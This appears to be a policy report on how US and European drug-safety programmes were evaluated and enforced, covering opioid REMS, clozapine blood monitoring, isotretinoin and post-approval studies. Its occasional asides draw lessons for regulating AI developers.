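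The FDA moved to change its TIRF REMS program in March 2019. *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the change followed a meeting of the agency's advisers and the publication of Rollman and colleagues' study. Doctors would have to document a patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and every outpatient would join a registry that recorded overdoses and other harms. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, acknowledged that there "may be a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior".

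The FDA also dropped two points from the programme's goals. The original goals said that doctors should prescribe the drugs "only to appropriate patients" and should avoid unsafe switches between products, which differ in how much fentanyl the body absorbs. The FDA said that it had never meant the programme to prevent prescribing for unapproved uses, which is generally legal, and that unsafe switches seemed to be rare. The auditors worried that doctors would take the new wording as permission to prescribe the drugs for ordinary pain. They recommended using the registry to watch for both problems, and closed that recommendation as implemented in April 2024. But the registry came late. In September 2020, the FDA was still reviewing the companies' proposal for the new programme, nearly nine years after approving the original.

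### Did the fentanyl programme reduce harm?

In the FDA's 2017 review, abuse of the drugs and other serious outcomes seemed to have increased relative to the number of prescriptions since the programme began. The agency later discovered that these figures were inflated. The auditors accepted its assurance that this did not undermine its conclusions at the time, but the inflated trend is poor evidence that the programme failed.

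It is also unclear how many deaths involved an unapproved use of the drugs. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that as many as 57% of 291 deaths associated with the drugs may have, but the companies could confirm such a use in only 4%. The rest of the 57%, about 53% of the deaths, were cases in which nobody knew why the patient had been taking the drug.

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence, based on prescriptions paid for between 2010 and 2014 by Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people. The researchers projected the trend from before March 2012 forward, as a rough estimate of what would have happened without the risk mitigation programme, and compared it with what did happen. They also checked whether prescriptions for all opioids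 changed at the same time, which would have suggested another cause, and found that they did not.

Before the programme, about 30% of patients starting one of these drugs had no known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began and then by about 2% a month. The programme therefore probably prevented some of the most dangerous prescribing, which neither the surveys nor the companies' claims analyses could show. Doris Auth, one of the paper's authors, worked for the FDA, but the method is sound and the paper includes results unfavourable to the agency.

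Total prescribing of the drugs fell by 27% at first but had returned almost to its old level by mid-2013. The rebound coincided with the rise of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose manufacturer promoted it aggressively and helped doctors and patients with the programme's paperwork. In 2019 a jury found executives of the company guilty of bribing medical practitioners to prescribe it. The initial fall was about the same for patients with and without cancer, so the programme seems to have kept the drugs from some of the people they were meant for.

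The 30% in this study and the 51% in the companies' report are not comparable, because the two analyses covered different groups of patients and measured tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days, while the companies looked only at the days just before the fentanyl prescription. Still, anyone with access to Medicare records could have measured the programme's effect on prescribing, because the records from before it began already existed.

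### Voluntary training for long-acting opioids

The FDA approved a much looser REMS in 2012 for long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone and morphine. Far more people take these drugs, and they contributed heavily to the American overdose epidemic. The programme's goal was to reduce addiction, accidental overdose and death. Its main tool was a set of voluntary training courses for doctors, which the manufacturers paid for.

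Most prescribers did not take the opioid courses. The target was to train 192,000 prescribers, or 60% of the 320,000 who prescribed these drugs, within four years of the first course. The companies reached 88,316, less than half that number. They blamed competition from other opioid courses and confusion about which ones counted. Inspections at different times found that 10% to 31% of the courses checked had failed to disclose their funding properly or to resolve conflicts of interest.

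In a 2019 study, *Evaluation of the Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing...*, Heyward, Olson and colleagues (much the same group as Rollman's) examined 9,739 pages of documents on the programme. The FDA had agreed with the companies to judge the programme on eight measures. After three years, and again after four, the agency had enough data to assess only two of them, the number of doctors trained and the content of the courses. It could not assess whether the programme had changed prescribing, access to pain relief or the number of overdoses.

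The FDA then lowered its aims. When it reviewed the fifth year's report, it told the companies that the overdose data were for tracking national trends, not for judging the programme. In 2018 it extended the programme to short-acting opioids and changed its goal from reducing harm to educating health workers. That goal is much easier to measure, but a programme could fully meet it while overdoses kept rising.

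The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended making the training compulsory, as nearly all of the FDA's advisers had in 2016. The FDA refused, for fairly good reasons. A REMS can enforce training only by having pharmacies check each prescriber before dispensing the drug. About 9,000 doctors were prescribing the fentanyl products, but compulsory training for all opioids would have covered 1.5 million prescribers and 67,000 pharmacies, and patients in pain might have gone home without their medicine because of a missing record. The advisers themselves had wanted to tie the training to doctors' licences or to their federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs. According to its website, the Office of Inspector General accepted an alternative and closed the recommendation in April 2024.

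### Why the measurements failed

To know whether a programme worked, the FDA needed to know what would have happened without it. The simplest approach would have been to compare doctors who took the training with similar doctors who didn't, before and after the training. The FDA suggested studies of this kind after the third year, and later a randomised experiment. But by 2017 the companies had not carried out the studies of harm it wanted.

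Instead, the companies surveyed doctors who had taken the training and a separate group who supposedly hadn't. The trained doctors scored slightly higher, 85% against 80%. But the companies had not tested either group beforehand, so the trained doctors may have known more before the training. In the fourth year, a third of the supposedly untrained group said they had taken a course. The FDA decided the comparison was meaningless and asked the companies to stop making it.

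At the same time, states were setting up databases to track prescriptions, and doctors were receiving new guidelines to prescribe fewer opioids. The companies reported that prescriptions for long-acting opioids and the harm from them had fallen, but the FDA found that both had been falling before the programme began. According to Heyward and colleagues, prescriptions for long-acting opioids fell by 7% in one analysis, while those for short-acting opioids, which had no REMS at the time, fell by 16%, so something other than the programme was clearly reducing opioid use. The companies also pointed to fewer fatal overdoses in Florida, Oregon and Washington, but the documents contain no reason for choosing those three states.

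Combining data from several manufacturers also hid differences between their products. A joint programme spares doctors from enrolling separately for every brand, but its reports average the brands together. After five years, the FDA knew that doctors were prescribing rapid-acting fentanyl for unapproved uses but could not tell whether one product, such as Subsys, was responsible. This was a serious gap, and the FDA had to ask for separate figures in the sixth year's report.

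The companies mainly measured what was easy to count. Toyserkani and colleagues classified the 540 measurements planned for 18 strict programmes that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018, after the first audit. The typical programme had 31 measurements. About 18 concerned how well people carried out its procedures, and only two or three concerned its effects on patients, a category that included what patients knew. Procedures are worth checking, since a programme can't work if nobody follows it. But in the fentanyl case, the measures of enrolment and knowledge looked good while the drugs were reaching the wrong patients.

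### Late reviews and weak enforcement

Better measurements would have helped only if the FDA had acted on them in time. The makers of long-acting opioids submitted their third-year report in July 2015 and waited about a year for the FDA's comments. Their next report was due five weeks after those comments arrived, so it used the same methods the FDA had just rejected. The agency finished reviewing that report in August 2017 but did not send its comments until February 2018, 17 months after receiving it.

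The FDA blamed a lack of staff. In its reply to the auditors, which the HHS Office of Inspector General published with the report, it said that six specialists led the review of about 50 assessments a year, some of them very long. "Without additional staffing, we will never attain the goal of timely review," it wrote. An AI regulator would have the same problem and much less time, because a developer may replace its model before anyone finishes reviewing the first report on it.

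The FDA also had few penalties it could usefully threaten. It could stop shipments, but that could deprive patients of a drug they need. The auditors considered neither stopping shipments nor the existing fines practical for minor breaches, such as failing to hand over data that a company already has, and suggested a simpler system of fines. As of September 2019, the FDA had found no violations of either opioid programme.

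The companies had submitted their reports, run the surveys and paid for the courses, and the FDA told the auditors that the companies had acted in good faith. The rules required this work and a report on its results. A company could therefore comply fully with a programme that was not protecting patients, and the FDA usually responded by revising the programme.

### The European record

European regulators also ask companies to check whether their safety measures work, and companies can enter the studies in a public register. Vora, Artime and colleagues (2018), in *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures*, searched the 872 studies registered from 2010 to August 2016, most of which addressed other questions about drugs already on sale. They found 76 studies on risk minimisation, some of them only planned. Nineteen studies had evaluated a measure's effectiveness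 and published results.

Those 19 studies used 42 measures of success, and Vora and colleagues classified half of the measures as successful. That result is weaker than it sounds. Most studies had not set a pass mark in advance, so a measure could count as successful because the study's own authors said it was. There was also no category for failure, and a measure that missed its pass mark counted as "inconclusive". Several members of Vora's team worked for Bayer, a drug company, though they reported these rules openly.

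The results also depended on the type of study. In surveys, 13 of 19 measures succeeded. In studies that used existing data such as medical records, only 8 of 23 did, and for another 13 the reports gave too little information to judge. This fits the fentanyl case, where people's answers were better than their behaviour.

One survey concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that can cause weight gain and high blood sugar. The manufacturer had sent doctors educational material about monitoring patients for these effects. The survey's result on monitoring was a success, but its result on whether the doctors had received the material was inconclusive. Even if the monitoring was good, the company had little basis for crediting the material, because many of the doctors may never have seen it.

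A few studies did better. In one, researchers watched 40 patients and carers after home training to see whether they could correctly inject romiplostim, a drug for a bleeding disorder. The study was small, but it tested the behaviour the training was supposed to produce.

### The FDA's defence

The FDA has argued that poor data do not prove that a programme failed. *Opioid REMS*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that after one review of the long-acting opioid programme, the agency found little evidence that safety had changed but also nothing to show that the programme was ineffective. The agency also publicly disputed the criticism published by Heyward and colleagues, according to FDAnews' *FDA Fires Back at Study Critiquing Opioid REMS Strategy* (2020).

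The FDA is right that a study too weak to detect a benefit is also too weak to rule one out, and Fleischman and colleagues found a benefit in the fentanyl programme that the official assessments had missed. The critics also had interests of their own. One member of the Johns Hopkins group co-founded a consultancy whose clients include people suing opioid makers, and another was an unpaid witness for the city of Baltimore in its case against them. Sarpatwari and colleagues described the evidence on REMS in general as mixed, which seems fair.

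But this defence is weaker for a drug that the FDA allows on sale only because of its safety programme. If nobody knows whether the fentanyl programme works, nobody knows whether the drugs it covers should be on the market, and the manufacturers can keep selling them in the meantime.

Heyward and colleagues recommended that the FDA publish a credible plan for evaluating each programme when approving it, and directly measure the behaviour the programme is meant to change. A pairing requirement for AI could go further by setting a deadline for that evidence and restricting the model's release if the developer misses it. The developer would then have a reason to collect good data, an incentive the opioid manufacturers largely lacked.

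## Which drug risk plans reduced harm, and what did they cost?

The blood-testing programme for clozapine has the strongest evidence of saving lives, though it probably saved fewer than its supporters estimated. Four other well-known programmes either failed to change what doctors did or changed it without a measurable drop in harm. Withholding a drug until someone has seen a test result seems to work better than relying on training or promises, but only if the test can reveal the danger in time.

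### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped. In a small share of patients, it causes agranulocytosis, a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Even an ordinary infection can then be fatal. According to *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias*, weekly blood monitoring dates from 1975, when doctors in Finland reported nine such deaths.

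When American sales of clozapine began in February 1990, the manufacturer ran a registry with a "no blood, no drug" rule. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) describes how the registry worked. The doctor sent the pharmacist the patient's current white cell count, and the pharmacist dispensed one week's supply. A patient whose count fell below 2,000 per cubic millimetre had to stop taking clozapine permanently. The registry also checked whether each new patient had already had the reaction, because a second episode usually comes faster and is more dangerous.

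Over the first five years, 99,502 patients took clozapine, 382 developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of it. Honigfeld and colleagues calculated that without the registry there might have been 995 cases and up to 149 deaths. For cases, they assumed a 1% risk, the low end of what older research had found. For deaths, they used the fatality rate for a different drug, the antidepressant mianserin, which they put at about 20%. But 20% of 995 is 199, and they do not explain why their figure of 149 is closer to 15%. Novartis, which made clozapine, funded the work and had employed four of the five authors.

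Later evidence casts doubt on the number of cases prevented. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, an expert statement from the European Clozapine Task Force, cites a meta-analysis of 108 studies covering almost 450,000 users, which found agranulocytosis equally common in studies done before and after blood monitoring began in 1990. Three-quarters of patients with a mildly low count never developed the severe form. The gap between 995 and 382 cases may therefore be due more to how the older studies chose patients or counted cases than to the registry.

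Testing could still save lives by catching each case before an infection sets in. In the 1970s, as many as half of patients died when doctors diagnosed the condition only after an infection, but none died when a blood test found it first and the patient promptly stopped the drug. In the registry, about 3% of patients with agranulocytosis died. At a fatality rate of 15% to 20%, the same 382 cases would have caused 57 to 76 deaths, so the registry may have prevented roughly 45 to 65 deaths. This estimate is rough because it still relies on data about mianserin and ignores improvements in treating infections, but it does not assume that blood tests prevent agranulocytosis.

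The registry's effect on behaviour is clearer. Honigfeld and colleagues estimate that doctors did 30% to 45% of the blood tests in the 1970s, compared with 97% under the registry. The check on new patients kept only 13 people off clozapine. *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths related to agranulocytosis* reports that the registry initially refused the drug 28 times and later cleared 15 of those patients.

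### Bosentan

Bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, can damage the liver. Its risk programme required a liver test before treatment and every month afterwards, much as clozapine's required blood counts. But the programme relied on the doctor's word that the first test had been done, and on the patient's word for the later ones, instead of requiring laboratory results.

Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing*, searched insurance claims for the required tests among 742 people who started bosentan between November 2001 and March 2013. Only 70.5% had a liver test in the 90 days before their first supply. Among those who received the drug at least 12 times, between 53% and 64% had a recent test before any given refill. Of all patients, 29.3% had tests before fewer than half of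 their supplies.

Insurance claims miss some tests, such as those at free clinics, so the true testing rates are probably higher. Blanchette and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding patients with a second insurer and assuming that any hospital stay of two days or more included a test. Results from a second database were slightly worse. A 2006 letter reminding doctors about the tests had no visible effect. The FDA tightened the programme in October 2012, but the study ended too soon afterwards to show whether that helped.

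The study did not measure whether missed tests led to liver damage. Three of the 742 patients were diagnosed with acute liver failure while taking bosentan, which is too few to answer that question.

### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin is a very effective acne drug that causes severe birth defects. The FDA has required a series of programmes to prevent pregnancies among patients, and the current one, iPLEDGE, began in 2006. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* describes its monthly routine for women. The doctor confirms in a central database that the patient has had counselling, has tested negative for pregnancy and is using two contraceptives. The patient then confirms both contraceptives herself. The pharmacy can dispense the drug only if both confirmations are made within seven days of the test.

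iPLEDGE replaced SMART, a programme that relied on a sticker that the doctor put on the prescription. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared the two programmes using Kaiser Permanente records from California. They followed 8,344 women through 9,912 courses of treatment and confirmed each pregnancy from medical charts. The rate of exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

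There were only 29 exposed pregnancies, so the study could have missed a real improvement. Its results are consistent with anything from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase. The study also can't show whether iPLEDGE is better than no programme, because it compared iPLEDGE with SMART, which was already fairly strict.

Canada's programme, by comparison, is voluntary. It recommends two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two contraceptives during it. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability of Media Coverage* describes a Canadian study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces. The researchers found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on how they defined a pregnancy, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses. The iPLEDGE rate at Kaiser falls within that range. The two studies counted pregnancies differently, so they don't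 establish that the programmes work equally well, but they provide no evidence that compulsory checks made a large difference.

Pregnancies continued under iPLEDGE. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites more than 4,600 reported between 2006 and 2017. As with thalidomide, pregnancy tests can keep the drug from a woman who is already pregnant but cannot prevent a pregnancy from starting during treatment.

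### Natalizumab

Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disorder. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but its makers, Biogen and Elan, withdrew it three months later after trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection. The drug returned in 2006 with a compulsory registry, and only certified centres could give the infusions. Staff ask about new symptoms before each infusion, and doctors regularly report on the patient's health and use of other drugs that weaken the immune system.

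The infection did not become rarer after the drug returned. In 2006 researchers estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000, based on three cases among roughly 3,100 patients who had taken natalizumab for an average of 18 months. By the end of February 2012, Biogen had counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients worldwide, or about 2 in 1,000. The risk rises with time on the drug, and many patients had by then taken it for longer, so these figures do not prove that the registry failed. But asking about symptoms can only detect an infection that has already begun, so stopping the drug at that point may save the patient's life but cannot prevent the infection.

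The registry was more useful for finding out who was at risk. It recorded how many Americans had taken natalizumab and for how long, and Biogen combined this with trial data, blood samples and foreign records. Three factors raised the risk of PML: antibodies to the virus that causes it, earlier use of immune-suppressing drugs, and more than two years on natalizumab. In their study of doctors, Sarpatwari and colleagues give the risk for a patient with all three as 11 in 1,000. Biogen put the risk for a patient without the antibodies below 1 in 10,000.

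An antibody test reached the American market in 2012, allowing doctors to move high-risk patients to other drugs. French neurologists later found that cases in France became rarer from 2013, once doctors there were choosing patients by these risk factors. Knowing the risk factors probably prevented more infections than the checklist did, and countries that never adopted the American programme could use that knowledge too.

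### Hydroxyethyl starch

Hydroxyethyl starch is a drip fluid that hospitals used to restore blood volume, for example after heavy bleeding. Large trials found that it caused kidney failure and deaths in critically ill patients and those with sepsis. In 2013 European regulators told doctors to stop giving it to these patients, but studies of hospital records showed that some doctors still did.

In January 2018 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspending the product. National regulators decided to try tighter restrictions first. Companies could supply only accredited hospitals, and accreditation required staff training. The companies also had to write to doctors, put warnings on the packaging and study whether doctors were following the rules.

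The study showed that doctors were still giving the fluid to patients who should not have received it. In February 2022 the committee again recommended suspension because it concluded that no further measure was likely to be effective enough. The European Commission ordered the suspension in May but let individual countries delay it by up to 18 months.

A strength of the European approach was that regulators required a measurement of what doctors did and then acted on the result. The American programme for rapid-acting fentanyl ran for longer without a major change or a withdrawal. But the European suspension came nine years after the first restrictions, and patients were at risk throughout. The accreditation rule controlled which hospitals could buy the fluid, but the danger depended on which patients received it.

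### Does blocking supply work better than informing?

The clozapine programme supports blocking supply until someone has done a check. Pharmacists saw a blood count before handing over the drug, and nearly all patients had their tests. Bosentan and hydroxyethyl starch are also consistent with this, because their restrictions did not check the patient's condition directly. The voluntary courses for opioid prescribers, which did not block supply, reached fewer than half of the intended doctors.

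The isotretinoin and natalizumab programmes check each patient repeatedly, but nobody has measured a clear reduction in pregnancies from the first or brain infections from the second. The most likely reason is that a pregnancy test or a list of symptoms reveals the harm only after it has started. In patients on clozapine, by contrast, white cell counts usually fall over several weeks, so a weekly test gives the doctor time to stop the drug before the patient gets an infection.

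A block therefore seems to work when it depends on the result of a check that can detect trouble before the harm occurs. This is a reasonable guess from five cases. The favourable figures for clozapine came from its manufacturer's registry, while outside researchers used insurance claims or medical records to study bosentan and isotretinoin. An independent study of clozapine's early years might have produced less favourable figures.

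The bosentan record is a reason not to accept an AI developer's word that it has tested a safeguard. A requirement to ship mitigations with new capabilities would be stronger if release depended on the test result and someone outside the company could see that result.

### The burden on patients and doctors

Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 63 patients and carers in 2016 and 2017 about four drugs with strict programmes: natalizumab, riociguat for high blood pressure in the lungs, sodium oxybate for narcolepsy, and vigabatrin for epilepsy. Of those interviewed, 34 (54%) described difficulties getting their drug that had nothing to do with insurance. Some natalizumab patients had to travel because their nearest infusion centre had not enrolled, and one had a doctor who was not in the programme. A riociguat patient spent almost a month arranging the forms and finding a certified pharmacy.

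Fifteen people (24%) thought the requirements were excessive. Others found them reassuring, and one natalizumab patient decided to take the drug partly because doctors would be monitoring the risk closely. Twenty (32%) mistakenly thought the programme was meant to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor, for instance by protecting the company from lawsuits. Some also disliked having to share their medical information with a drug company to get treatment.

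Everyone interviewed for the study had taken one of the drugs or cared for someone who had, so it missed people who gave up on the paperwork or whose doctors never offered the drug because of it. The study describes the inconvenience fairly well but cannot show how many patients went without treatment.

In their later study, Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed the same drugs. Most thought the programmes had little effect on their practice, because they would have warned and tested their patients anyway. One natalizumab prescriber called the programme "superfluous", while another said the forms took a minute. Several complained that the forms did not connect to their electronic records, so staff had to do the work twice.

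A doctor's belief that the programme changes nothing is weak evidence that it has no effect, since few people would admit to skipping safety tests. One riociguat prescriber admitted that without the monthly reminder, "we probably would be a little slacker". Of the 31 doctors, 28 worked at academic medical centres, where they are likely to know these drugs well and have staff to handle the forms. Several thought the programmes were more useful to doctors who saw only one or two such patients a year. Those doctors would probably also find the paperwork hardest to manage.

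### Patients who never got clozapine

The restrictions on clozapine may have done the most harm. About a quarter of people with a first episode of schizophrenia eventually fail to respond to at least two other drugs, according to *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*. The share may be as high as a third if it includes those who respond at first and later relapse. Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for these patients, yet psychiatrists have long described it as badly underused.

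Untreated schizophrenia is itself dangerous. Honigfeld and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,072 clozapine patients in which overall mortality was lower than among comparable people not taking the drug, mainly because far fewer died by suicide. Part of that difference may be because people well enough to attend weekly blood tests were already at lower risk. But if even some of it was due to clozapine, a programme that kept many patients from the drug could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

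Nobody knows how much of the underuse the registry caused. Doctors may have avoided clozapine because they feared its side effects, and patients may have disliked the blood draws, which any sensible monitoring would require. Honigfeld and colleagues suggest that the weekly visits may also have helped some patients by giving staff a chance to notice that they were suicidal.

The testing almost certainly continued longer than necessary. In the meta-analysis that the European task force cites, 84% of agranulocytosis cases occurred within the first 18 weeks and 89% within the first year. The task force also reports that among 26,000 users in Australia and New Zealand, the risk of a dangerously low count became negligible after two years. As early as the 1990s, the FDA's advisers recommended less frequent tests after six months, but patients still had to be tested regularly for as long as they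 took the drug.

### Keeping samples from generic companies

Some manufacturers also used safety programmes to protect their sales. A company that wants to sell a generic copy has to test it against the original, which usually takes a few thousand doses. It would normally buy these from a wholesaler, but a strict REMS often prevents this. Several brand manufacturers refused to sell samples directly, and some argued that the safety programme did not allow it.

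Mylan, a generic manufacturer, sued Celgene in 2014 over samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide, and the companies settled in 2019. By May 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies struggling to get samples. The agency could confirm that a sale would not breach the safety programme but could not force the manufacturer to sell. The 2007 Act already forbade this use of a REMS but gave generic companies no effective way to enforce the ban.

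The CREATES Act, which became law in December 2019, lets a generic company sue if the manufacturer does not supply enough samples on reasonable terms, normally within 31 days. For a drug with a strict REMS, the generic company first needs the FDA's authorisation, which depends on its plan for handling the samples safely. A court can order the sale and make the manufacturer pay a penalty of up to its revenue from the drug during the delay. This penalty is a much stronger deterrent than the fines for breaching a REMS.

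The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a version of the bill would save the federal government nearly $4 billion over ten years. Patients paid higher prices but got no extra safety, since a laboratory can follow handling rules as well as a pharmacy can. A regulator that lets a company control access to its product for safety reasons has to check that the company is not also shutting out rivals.

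### Ending the programmes

The FDA ended the clozapine programme on June 13, 2025, after reviewing 20 years of data, including studies with the Department of Veterans Affairs and a Boston hospital (FDA, 2025). It concluded that the drug could still cause a severe loss of white blood cells, but that doctors understood this risk much better than they had in 1989. Patients and carers had also told the FDA's advisers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

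The FDA still recommends blood tests for patients on clozapine, and the label still carries the agency's most prominent type of warning. But pharmacists no longer have to see a test result before dispensing the drug. In effect, the FDA now relies on information alone instead of blocking supply when a result is missing. This may well be the right decision after 35 years, because the old programme had helped make testing a habit among psychiatrists. But that habit could weaken as new doctors start prescribing without having used the registry.

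It will take time to learn whether ending the clozapine programme led to more deaths from agranulocytosis. The European task force estimates that agranulocytosis kills about one in every 7,700 users. Even if that rate doubled, there would be only one or two extra deaths among 10,000 new patients, which researchers could easily miss. They can measure missed blood tests much sooner. They should also count how many more people get clozapine and whether fewer of them die by suicide, because wider access was a main reason for ending the programme.

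In the same month, the FDA removed the programmes for CAR-T treatments, which are cancer therapies made from patients' own immune cells. The FDA (2025) cited doctors' growing experience, established guidelines for managing the immune and neurological reactions, and stable reporting of these reactions. It also shortened the required stay near a hospital after treatment from four weeks to two, which should help people in rural areas most. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers.

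CLL Society's *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025) welcomed, on behalf of people with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the FDA's decision to drop the safety programme. But it expected little immediate effect on access, because the treatments are still expensive and complicated and few hospitals offer them. If the group is right, the programme was a fairly small part of what kept patients from treatment.

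For other drugs, the FDA has removed only some of the requirements. In autumn 2025, it dropped the birth-defect part of bosentan's programme but kept the part on liver damage, Pharma Now reports. In 2026 the agency loosened the rules for isotretinoin, and in November it told the makers of thalidomide and related drugs to make similar changes. NCPA, an association of community pharmacists, describes the new isotretinoin rules in *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026). Doctors may let patients take pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment, but tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. A patient who misses the seven-day window to collect the drug can take another test immediately instead of waiting. Doctors no longer have to document counselling every month for patients who cannot become pregnant.

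The FDA (2026) approved these changes on February 9 and said they would take effect after 180 days, in early August. By June the date had moved to November 15, according to NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026). But the FDA had been relaxing its enforcement of the pregnancy-testing rules since October 2023, so researchers could already compare pregnancies before and after October 2023. Isotretinoin has enough young female patients that this comparison would be more informative than the Kaiser study, which included 29 pregnancies.

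## Does the follow-up promised at approval happen?

Companies finish many of the studies that the FDA orders when it approves a drug, but often years late, and the FDA cancels many of the others. Of the 316 studies the FDA ordered in fiscal year 2018, companies had completed 112 to its satisfaction by September 2024. Companies seem to finish sooner if they start the study before approval, when the FDA can still refuse to let them sell the drug.

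Some of a drug's dangers can be found only after approval. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug kills one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about an 82% chance of including no such death. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* explains that trials also tend to exclude people who are pregnant, have other diseases or take other medicines. Regulators look for the remaining dangers by collecting reports of suspected harm and ordering companies to do further studies.

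### Reports of suspected harm

Anyone in the United States can tell the FDA about a suspected side effect. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the label must report it within 15 days. European countries set up reporting schemes after the thalidomide disaster, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*. The reports cost little to collect and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for.

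However, most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the regulator, and AI incident-reporting laws may well have the same weakness. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions.

The reports also don't include the people who took the drug without trouble, so the FDA can't calculate a rate from them. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. Either the drug was unusually dangerous, or doctors were reporting bleeding they wouldn't have reported in a patient on warfarin, the familiar alternative.

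To find out, the FDA used the pilot version of Sentinel, a system for searching health records that grew out of the 2007 Act. Sentinel sends a query to insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return the results. In 2012 the results showed that new users of dabigatran were not bleeding more often than new users of warfarin. The comparison was fairly crude, and a later FDA study of Medicare patients did find more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran, along with fewer strokes and deaths. But Sentinel gave the agency a comparison group about two years after approval, so it didn't have to wait for the manufacturer to run a study.

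### From a signal to a warning

Regulators call a possible new danger a signal. FDA staff first look for other explanations. If reports and health records aren't enough to tell whether the danger is real, the agency can order the manufacturer to study it. If the danger seems real, the agency can require a new warning on the label, impose a REMS or try to remove the drug from the market.

Withdrawing a drug can take years even when the evidence is bad. In 2016 the FDA gave early approval to Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. By 2024, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), follow-up trials had failed to show that it prevented deaths or liver transplants, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but let sales continue while it considered more data, including a more favourable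 comparison with untreated patients. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug at the agency's request.

Downing, Shah and colleagues measured how often the FDA finds new dangers in drugs after approving them. They followed all 222 new drugs that it approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one serious safety action after approval. The 123 actions included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind), 59 public safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time to a drug's first action was 4.2 years.

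These figures show that follow-up finds dangers, and that many people take a drug before it does. They don't measure how many dangers the FDA missed. The share of drugs with a safety action also depends heavily on what counts as one. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs, after a median of 2.2 years, but it counted ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and the FDA or the manufacturer withdrew two for safety reasons.

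### Studies the FDA orders

The FDA orders follow-up studies for most new drugs, not just those with a REMS. Of the 110 it approved from 2009 to 2012, 88% had at least one required study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The agency may require a study to investigate a known risk, test the drug in children or confirm that it works. Companies also agree to some studies voluntarily.

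In 2017 Woloshin and colleagues published an analysis of the 614 studies that the FDA had ordered in 2009 and 2010, as Lincoln Daily News reported. After five to six years, companies had completed 54%, 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started, according to RAPS's *FDA Disputes Article*. FDA officials objected to the analysis. Some of the 20% may not have been late, because a study is still on schedule if its planned start date hasn't arrived. But the FDA's reports at the time counted studies it had cancelled as "completed".

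Drug and biologics firms had 1,636 required studies open on September 30, 2024, and 30% of those studies were behind schedule. These are the newest official figures, from FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published in April 2026.

| Purpose of the study | Open | Behind schedule | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Testing the drug in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
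| Confirming the benefit after an accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Confirming a drug that the FDA approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |

The FDA measures most of these studies against their original schedules, even where it has since agreed to more time, which makes companies look somewhat worse. But the total also includes many studies too new to be late. Of the studies ordered in fiscal year 2024, 87% had not started and were not yet due to start.

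The studies from fiscal year 2018 are a better test, because companies had had at least six years to do them. Companies had completed 35% to the FDA's satisfaction, and the FDA had not yet decided on the final reports for another 6%. The FDA had cancelled 20%, and 24% were late. The rest were still on schedule, including 13 studies that had not yet begun.

The FDA may cancel a study because the company has withdrawn the drug, or because the study would no longer be feasible or useful. These are often good reasons. But delay can make a study infeasible, for example if doctors now regard the drug as standard treatment and few patients will accept a placebo. If the FDA cancels such a study, the company no longer counts as late, even though the safety question may still be unanswered.

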